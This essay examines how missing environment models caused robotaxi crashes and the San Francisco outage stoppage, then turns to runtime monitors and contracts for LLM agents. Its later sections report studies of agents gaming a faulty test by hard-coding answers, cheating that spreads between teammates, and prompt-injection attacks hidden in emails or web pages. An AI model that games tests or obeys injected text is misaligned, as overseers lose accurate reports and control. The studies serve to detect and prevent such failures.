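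Restriction works even better when the operator also controls who may enter. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998. Doors along the platform keep passengers off the track, so the designers need only a simple model of the little human behavior that remains there. The signaling system reserves a stretch of track for each train, much like the free spaces in Bozga and Sifakis's proof, except that no one can steer another train into it. Stopping is usually safe because the signaling system also holds back the train behind.

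Mining companies run driverless haul trucks in a similar way, in areas closed to the public. The people who enter have special training, and their vehicles transmit their positions to the control system. The trucks still interact with human drivers, and in 2014, at a mine in Western Australia, a driverless truck turned across the path of a manned water cart and the two collided. A mine operator can respond by changing the rules for everyone on the site, including the human drivers, but a robotaxi company can't set rules for a city's police officers or its other drivers. To get that kind of control, the company would need the city to reserve streets for automated vehicles, and its cars could then take passengers only where those streets go.

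## Crashes and stoppages traced to missing models of behavior

A robotaxi company can't set rules for the people its cars meet, so its software has to predict what they will do. When a prediction fails badly enough, the accident record often shows what the engineers had assumed. In the United States, the main records are investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the short recall forms in which companies give their own account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

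The cases are six crashes, a series of traffic violations and one citywide stoppage, all between 2018 and 2025. The question for each is whether engineers would have found the hazard beforehand if they had modeled the other party as a component with a range of possible behaviors.

### People missing from the model

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with an operator behind the wheel. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor faults.

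According to the NTSB report, the software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and a goal typical of its class. For a car in a lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, though it might predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, but switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it stopped using her earlier positions. For most of the approach it therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

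Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But adding a goal for jaywalkers would probably not have saved the victim, because the software would have applied it only to objects it classified as pedestrians. Keeping a record of her earlier positions would have helped more.

The car had room to stop. Its software could brake at up to 7 m/s², reaching that rate over 1.4 seconds, so the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s. It was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. But the software took until 1.2 seconds before impact to predict that the woman would be fully in the car's path. It then held off braking for a second in case of a false alarm, relying on the operator without alerting her. She had been looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show.

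Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. The company also put a second operator in each test car and began monitoring operators' attention. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

To expose this hazard, engineers would have needed to model both a pedestrian who may cross anywhere and the car's own perception, in which an object's class can change at any time. A search could then have found a run in which the class keeps changing and the software treats a moving person as stationary. Engineers also needed a model of the operator, because the design assumed that one person would notice a danger and take over within about a second. The NTSB found that Uber could have checked recordings of its operators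 but rarely did.

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, and drove forward about 6 m with her underneath it.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the reports Cruise commissioned. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but the software did not consider that possibility. The Cruise car kept its speed after the Nissan hit her, then sped up slightly. It could still have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked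 her.

The dragging came from a separate decision. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), one subsystem determined whether the car should pull over or stay put after a collision, based partly on where the impact was. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped when it detected a slipping wheel, but might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

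The consultants Cruise hired identified no hardware or software failure, so this looks like the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which no component failed. The control structure may also have contributed. Koopman notes that Cruise had faced intense criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, which could have encouraged its engineers to make the cars clear the road quickly. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving.

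A contract for the pullover maneuver could have exposed the hazard without anyone anticipating the Nissan. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the sensors could not guarantee that because the car's body blocks part of their view nearby. But to write that contract, the engineers would have needed a variable for the space under the car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the software so that the car would remain stopped in the same situation.

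### Wrong predictions about other vehicles

In four of the crashes, the model included the other vehicle, but the software predicted its movement wrongly. On June 3, 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic as another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns with a limit of 25 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the Cruise software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The oncoming car went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

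The police put most of the blame on the other driver. But the prediction failed because it assumed that driver would follow the traffic rules, which required a car in that lane to turn. A verifier that models only legal movements by other drivers would also have missed the possibility of the car going straight. If the engineers had allowed for both movements, they would have found that stopping partway through the intersection protects their car if the other one turns but endangers it if the other one goes straight.

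Cruise stopped making such turns until it had new software. It says the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision, and reports that the collision was the only such event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Because that is a single event, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. At either rate, a guided search that controls the other driver's speed and path would probably find a similar collision much sooner than random simulation.

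Zoox had a similar problem in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. A car edged out of a driveway toward the lane of an empty robotaxi and then stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox says its software assigned too much confidence to the prediction that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time to avoid a collision, which injured no one.

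Zoox paused its driverless service and within two days had used simulation and analysis to confirm that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It then resumed driverless driving in lower-speed areas, and by April 17 all its vehicles on public roads had new software. Zoox's tools could apparently represent this hazard, which is good evidence that simulation can help find such hazards, although Zoox already knew what to simulate. To find it before the crash, a person or search algorithm would have had to try a driver who creeps forward and then stops, at the right speed.

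In the Cruise crash of March 23, 2023, a more detailed model did harm. The software represented an articulated bus as two linked sections. As a San Francisco bus pulled out ahead of a Cruise car, its rear section hid its front section from the car. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving and that the rear would follow. The car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) traces the error to a software release from that January. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

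A much simpler model would have been safer. A car that keeps the distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or by Bozga and Sifakis, has room to stop if the bus brakes, even if its model doesn't represent the bus as two sections.

Two Waymo collisions in Phoenix show how one wrong prediction can affect several cars. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the pickup too. Both Waymos were empty and the damage was minor. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

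NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles, all of which had new software by January 12. It does not give the path the software predicted. But a model that assumes vehicles travel roughly in the direction they face, or directly behind whatever is towing them, can't produce this case. Engineers who let the direction of travel vary independently could have found the hazard without thinking of tow trucks.

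### Working parts that interact badly

In late 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off. The feature had not caused this behavior before the update. A function for avoiding one problem created another, as may also have happened in the freeway construction zones of 2026.

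Police issued 12 citations, but no collisions occurred. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes, and updated all 3,067 vehicles in November. Staying stopped for the bus now takes priority over getting out of the way.

In contract terms, the new predictor did not refine the old one, because the priority-vehicle feature relied on some property that the new predictions lacked. As with the duty to report at Walkerton, a refinement check would have caught this only if someone had written the property down. A requirement on the whole car, such as "The car stays stopped while the bus's lights are flashing", is easier to write because it doesn't refer to predictions, and engineers could test every new release against it with a simulated bus.

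On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars across the fleet asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some stood waiting in already congested streets.

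In March 2026, The Voice of San Francisco covered a city hearing on the outage. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area. The company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called its hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. The cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the outage and, through it, the stoppage.

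Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the problem an "operational management failure". Such a failure can happen when each car follows its normal procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistants can answer 35 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, if 800 cars each ask independently about once every 100 minutes, they make an average of 8 requests a minute and will practically never exceed 35.

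During an outage, each moving car might send a request every 10 minutes, so 350 moving cars would send 35 requests a minute. The assistants can release only 35 cars a minute, so in a steady state only 350 cars are moving at any time. The other 450 are stopped, each waiting about 13 minutes per request. A test of one car would not show this, because a lone car gets an immediate answer.

Modeling the assistance center as an explicit component would have exposed the hazard. In this example, the center can guarantee quick answers only if it receives at most 35 requests a minute. With 800 cars, each can ask no more than once every 23 minutes, compared with once every 3 minutes for a fleet of 100. Waymo says it adopted its confirmation procedure early in its deployment and that the procedure worked in smaller outages, so it may have been adequate until the fleet grew too large.

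Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants. He also noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, Waymo may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent.

A model of cars and assistants would still have left out part of what happened. Waymo kept the service running for a while, partly because the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic and partly so that passengers could finish their trips. In STAMP terms, Waymo's management was a controller acting on a wrong process model, and the faulty feedback came from the power company.

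Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during an outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to ask for help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the bottleneck, but a wrong instruction could now affect every car at once.

The change also doesn't cover other causes of gridlock. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* says some ran out of power and needed towing. Adding a component for the assistance center would not have exposed this hazard, because the model would have needed to include battery charge and a crowd leaving an event.

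### How far the cases support each view

The table sorts the eight cases by what was missing and gives an addition to the analysis that could have exposed each hazard.

| What was missing | Case | Addition that could have exposed the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| An actor, or a place where one could be | Uber in Tempe | A pedestrian who may cross anywhere, and perception that may reclassify her |
| | Cruise dragging | A person who may be under the car |
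| A behavior of an actor already in the model | Cruise left turn | A driver who may go straight from a turning lane |
| | Cruise and the bus | A bus that may brake at any time |
| | Waymo and the pickup | A vehicle that may not travel in the direction it faces |
| | Zoox in Las Vegas | A driver who may edge forward and then stop |
| An interaction among parts that each worked as designed | Waymo and school buses | A requirement on the whole car, tested after every update |
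| | San Francisco power cut | An assistance center with limited capacity |

Some of these placements are debatable. The software in Tempe did have a class for pedestrians, and the crash also involved classification and path prediction interacting badly. Before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its model included both the pedestrian and the Nissan and lacked only the possibility that they would collide.

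The four wrong predictions about vehicles are the best support for the contract-based view. In each case, engineers had already modeled the vehicle and needed to allow for one more behavior, which was not hard to express. Allowing for more behaviors makes a robotaxi more cautious. The extra caution hardly matters behind a bus, but could make the robotaxi very slow if it applied at every driveway.

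The Tempe and dragging cases are more mixed. A suitable component would have helped in both, but somebody would first have had to decide that the situation was possible. The reaction of Cruise's staff supports Leveson's claim that accidents come from conditions that designers had dismissed. Both cases also involved organizational factors, as Uber had removed its second operator and Cruise was under pressure to keep streets clear.

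The school-bus violations and the power cut fit Leveson's description of accidents best, since no part had to break. Neither shows that such interactions are beyond modeling, because the overload follows from simple arithmetic once the analysis includes the whole fleet and its assistants. Apparently no analysis had a wide enough scope. Leveson's top-down method starts from that scope, while a team verifying one car has no particular reason to consider it.

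These cases don't show how often environment models leave out something important, since they were included only because something went wrong. Hazards that engineers found and removed before anyone drove the car don't appear in recall forms. The additions in the table were also chosen with hindsight. A team working beforehand would have had thousands of equally plausible additions to choose from.

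The records are also uneven. A recall concerns a defect in a vehicle, so recall forms probably underrepresent hazards that involve a fleet, a city and a power company. Companies also control much of the evidence. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo refused in January to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret.

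### Crash rates and incomplete models

Waymo told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. For such a comparison, researchers divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with an estimated rate for human drivers. Like deaths per mile, the crash rate also reflects hazards that nobody has identified.

The figure is Waymo's own, and it depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. A fair comparison needs similar streets, times of day and weather, because a fleet that avoids difficult conditions will look safer than drivers who can't. It also needs the same definition of a crash for both groups, which is a bigger problem for minor collisions than for serious injuries because human drivers often don't report minor collisions.

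Serious crashes are also rare, which makes the percentage uncertain. Suppose human drivers would have had 25 such crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 3. The reduction is 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 98%, even if the figure of 25 is exact. The robotaxis would still be clearly safer, but three crashes are too few to show much about which hazards remain.

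Crash rates also leave out harm without a collision. Waymo's crash count doesn't include the ambulance that waited 40 minutes or the school-bus violations. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, though the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving.

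An average over past miles can also hide a new fault. The bus crash and the school-bus violations followed software updates, which can reach every car in a fleet within days or weeks. So a fleet can have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still have serious gaps in its models. A hazard as rare as the one in Cruise's left turn barely changes the average, unless something like a power cut exposes hundreds of cars to the same gap on the same evening.

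## Checking assumptions during operation, and contracts for teams of AI agents

If engineers can't list all of a vehicle's assumptions before it goes into service, the vehicle can at least check the listed ones while it drives. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) recommends such checks alongside proofs and tests. The same idea applies to language-model agents, whose environment increasingly consists of other agents.

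### From an assumption to a monitor

An ordinary contract, A ⇒ G, requires nothing once A fails. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add an alarm:

(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm).

A run that violates the assumption now counts as a success only if the alarm goes off.

Engineers build the monitor by writing the assumption as a state machine that reads the component's inputs one by one and raises an alarm at the first input the assumption rules out. Sokolsky and colleagues use as an example a program that calculates distance traveled from a list of GPS points. Its contract assumes, among other things, that latitudes lie between −90 and 90, that times never run backward and that each point has its own line.

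The monitor checks only what the program reads. If the line breaks disappear from the input, a version of the program that reads one number at a time still works, but a version that reads one line at a time reads only the first point and reports the wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm, because every value the program read was legal.

### A monitor for the two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not protect a lead car from a driver who follows too closely. Suppose the lead car has a radar that measures the gap behind it. At 15 m/s, the car can make an emergency stop without being hit if the gap is at least 15 m, so a monitor raises an alarm when the gap is shorter. The car then slows early and gently, because a shorter gap is enough at a lower speed.

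Suppose the gap is 10 m. The lead car slows at 3 m/s² and reaches 7.5 m/s after 2.5 seconds. The follower reacts after 1 second, then brakes at 7.5 m/s² until it matches the lead car's speed. The gap shrinks to 7.5 m. At 7.5 m/s the follower covers 7.5 m while its driver reacts, so the gap is now just long enough for an emergency stop.

This response assumes that the follower will do more than copy the lead car's gentle braking. If the follower only copies it, one second late, the gap shrinks to 2.5 m, which is 5 m too short, as before. The lead car therefore has to keep measuring the gap and, if it doesn't recover, do something else, such as changing lanes.

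### What a monitor misses

The radar can't measure the follower's reaction time or the state of its brakes. Other assumptions can partly make up for missing measurements. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes a monitor that combines incomplete observations with a model of the system. The model lets the monitor reach some verdicts earlier and check properties involving events it can't observe. The lead car could estimate the following driver's reaction time from earlier, gentler braking, but only by assuming that the driver is still paying as much attention.

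No finite recording can confirm or refute some assumptions, such as the pedestrian crossing's assumption that someone will always eventually press the button again. In *Towards Partial Monitoring*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) call such properties non-monitorable and show that engineers can still build partial monitors for them.

A monitor may also detect a violation too late. If a car cuts in 10 m behind the lead car half a second before a child runs into the road, the alarm is correct, but the lead car has slowed by only 1.5 m/s when it has to brake hard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends specifying a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline and a responsible authority for each monitored assumption. It also warns that monitors can fail because of stale data, wrong thresholds or too many alerts, much as requests for confirmation overwhelmed Waymo's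 staff during San Francisco's power cut.

A monitor can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down, but it can sometimes detect the effects when one fails. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a tool called ModelPlex to check whether the verified model could have produced the latest change in the measurements. If it couldn't, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. Suppose a model has two cars, and neither exceeds 15 m/s or reverses. The gap between them then can't shrink by more than 1.5 m in a tenth of a second. If a third car pulls into a 25 m gap and leaves 10 m, the monitor raises an alarm even though the model contains no third car. It would give no warning of ice on the road, because ice doesn't change the gap until a car brakes.

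### Negotiating a new assumption

After an alarm, the component usually falls back on a response that engineers chose in advance. Reinecke and Schupp (2026), in *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction*, propose that components instead negotiate a new assumption. Rushby's assumption synthesis does its work before deployment, but this method starts from a violation during operation:

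1. A component detects that it can't meet its target under current conditions.
2. It identifies a smallest set of assumptions about its neighbors that it would have to change.
3. It calculates the full range of values that would let it meet the target.
4. It sends this range to the neighbor that controls the values.
5. The neighbor replies with a value in the range that also meets its own target, or refuses.

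In one example, a wind turbine stands behind another that reduces the wind's speed by 30%. The wind blows at 8 units and the downstream turbine converts 85% of what reaches it, so it produces 8 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 4.76, short of the required 6. It could meet its target if the loss were at most 2/17, or about 12%, so it sends the upstream turbine a request to keep the loss within that limit.

Reinecke and Schupp also ran a chain of a turbine, a controller and a household. The turbine's output must stay within 1 unit of the production goal, and the goal within 1 unit of the household's consumption. The household must run at least two of its appliances, which use 2, 3 and 1.5 units.

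| Wind speed | Result |
|---|---|
| 7 | All three appliances run, and no negotiation is necessary. |
| 6 | The controller lowers the production goal from 6.5 to 5.5. |
| 3 | The household switches off one appliance and uses 4.5; the goal falls to 3.55. |
| 1 | No two appliances use little enough, so the negotiation fails. |

At wind speed 3 every component meets its target, yet the turbine can produce only 2.55 units while the household uses 4.5. Each link in the chain allows an error of 1 unit, and the errors add up. No component has a target for the overall balance, so negotiation can't reveal the shortfall.

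The method is at an early stage and works only for chains. Each component needs an exact model of how its neighbors affect it, and those neighbors must be able to negotiate. A lead car could ask an automated follower for a longer gap, but it could not negotiate with a distracted human driver.

### Contracts for a single software agent

A software agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, for example to issue a refund or send an email. A monitor can check each call before it takes effect, which is much easier than predicting a driver. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, which translates an agent's assumption and guarantee into two state machines and follows both as the agent works. At any moment the contract has one of three verdicts:

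- Idle: the assumption has failed and nothing later can repair it, so the agent owes nothing.
- Fail: the guarantee has failed beyond repair, and the assumption has not.
- Active: neither has happened yet.

Suppose a contract requires an agent to get approval before a refund and lets it refund at most $42. If the agent proposes $50, the verdict becomes "fail" and ContrAgent blocks the call. If the contract also assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the service permanently breaks that assumption, the verdict becomes "idle". An operator can then see that the contract no longer provides protection. A duty to send a confirmation after each refund stays active until the agent sends it, and becomes a failure if the session ends first.

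Xiao and colleagues tested the method on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The written procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
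| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompted procedure blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is itself much less capable than current models, which would probably follow a prompted procedure better.

The test measures how well contracts enforce rules that someone has already written. In another test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that used text hidden in an email or web page to try to take over an agent. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block.

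ContrAgent treats other agents as part of the environment, and Xiao and colleagues leave the composition of several agents' contracts to future work.

### Computing the contract of a missing part

An engineer who delegates one part of a system to an AI agent usually describes the part's job and may forget what the neighboring parts need from it. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, propose calculating the part's contract from the others. If the system's contract is (A, G) and the existing parts together have the contract (A′, G′), the missing part gets the quotient:

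assumption: A ∩ G′

guarantee: (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′).

The new part may rely on the system's assumption and on what its neighbors guarantee. It must deliver the system's guarantee and keep its neighbors' assumptions true. In the two-car example, suppose the follower's contract already exists and the gap may be as short as 15 m. The quotient then requires the lead car to take at least 15 m to stop, which is the lower limit missing from the original contract for its brakes.

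Damera and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated warehouse robot that must stay 0.40 m away from a worker crossing its path. The missing part was the controller, which sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The robot's perception is accurate only if the robot turns slowly while a person is in view, so the quotient limits the turning rate. Because the controller can't observe the true distance to the worker, the engineers also tightened the contract to allow for errors and delays in the reported distance.

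The simulations covered 384 controller designs, each run with stand-ins for the controller's neighbors. The derived contract admitted 12 designs, all of which were safe even when the neighbors performed as badly as their contracts allow. A contract that stated only the robot's mission, tested with perfect neighbors, admitted 112 designs, of which 88 were unsafe. The derived contract also rejected at least 12 safe designs because of its added margins.

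After failing to write a controller that passed, Qwen 3.8, a language model with 27 billion parameters, chose designs from the list instead. In 30 ordinary runs of the full simulation, even an unsafe design it had chosen under the mission-only contract never came too close. The researchers then searched for difficult conditions that every neighbor's contract allowed. Under these conditions, the unsafe design came too close in 6 of 22 runs, once within 0.14 m. The design chosen under the derived contract stayed more than 1.4 m away in all four of its runs.

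This is good evidence that composition can expose an interaction that ordinary tests miss. It is weaker evidence that engineers need the calculation, because the language model also chose a safe design when the researchers described all the neighbors' limits in plain English. With the quotient, nobody has to remember those limits or update them by hand when a neighbor changes, but it can include only the limits in the neighbors' contracts. When the researchers delegated perception instead, the first full run revealed a lost laser scan, which their test scenarios had not covered.

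### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a team can also influence one another through the work they share. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each was told not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report a task it couldn't complete. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

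When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

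Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which agents saw the work of six neighbors without any labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents limited the final rate to 12%. On a second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

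A per-agent contract could easily include a rule against this failure, since the instructions already contained one and each cheat broke it. Enforcing the rule is harder, because a monitor can block an agent from editing the test file but can't easily tell a legitimate special case from a cheat. Vaid had the advantage of knowing which test was faulty.

A contract might leave out the agents' surroundings. The 7% figure describes an agent working alone, so anyone who relies on it for a team is assuming that the agent won't see a teammate's cheat. Vaid suggests that the system accept only work that passes hidden tests, which would make the grading system a component with its own guarantee. Agents also copied rejected cheats, so the system may have to remove those cheats from the shared record too. Vaid has not yet tested this.

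### Safety that no agent owns

In the cheating experiments, individual agents broke a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure closer to Leveson's description, in which agents do their assigned work but the system as a whole is less safe. A manager agent divided a software task among eight coder agents running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

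With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two other models. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's results on one task don't predict how a team of its copies will do on another.

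Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, or to try to fix the harm they found. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. On the recommender, it fell only from 12 to 10. These behaviors were not randomly assigned, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap.

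The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the original team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Manager publishes a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder becomes safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent replaces the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

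Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Publishing a specification helped on average, though unevenly across models. The specification barely changed how often agents tested the sepsis program, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules. The most reliable remedy combined the specification with a safety lead who had authority to change any file.

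Eight contracts that each cover one module could all hold while the finished program misses patients. A contract for the safety lead could add the missing duty to run the finished program on the training data before delivery and fix it if it catches too few cases. A monitor like ContrAgent could check whether the test ran and what the result was.

A contract for the whole program would also have exposed a problem before any coding began. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases costs at least

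(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The researchers had deliberately chosen goals that no program could meet together, and the training data had the same conflict. A consistency check could find this, but someone would still have to decide which goal should give way.

Neither study tested enforced contracts. Researchers could test them by giving some teams only per-agent contracts and others those plus a contract for the whole task. As in the proposed tests on past accidents, the people writing the contracts should not know which failures the researchers have in mind.
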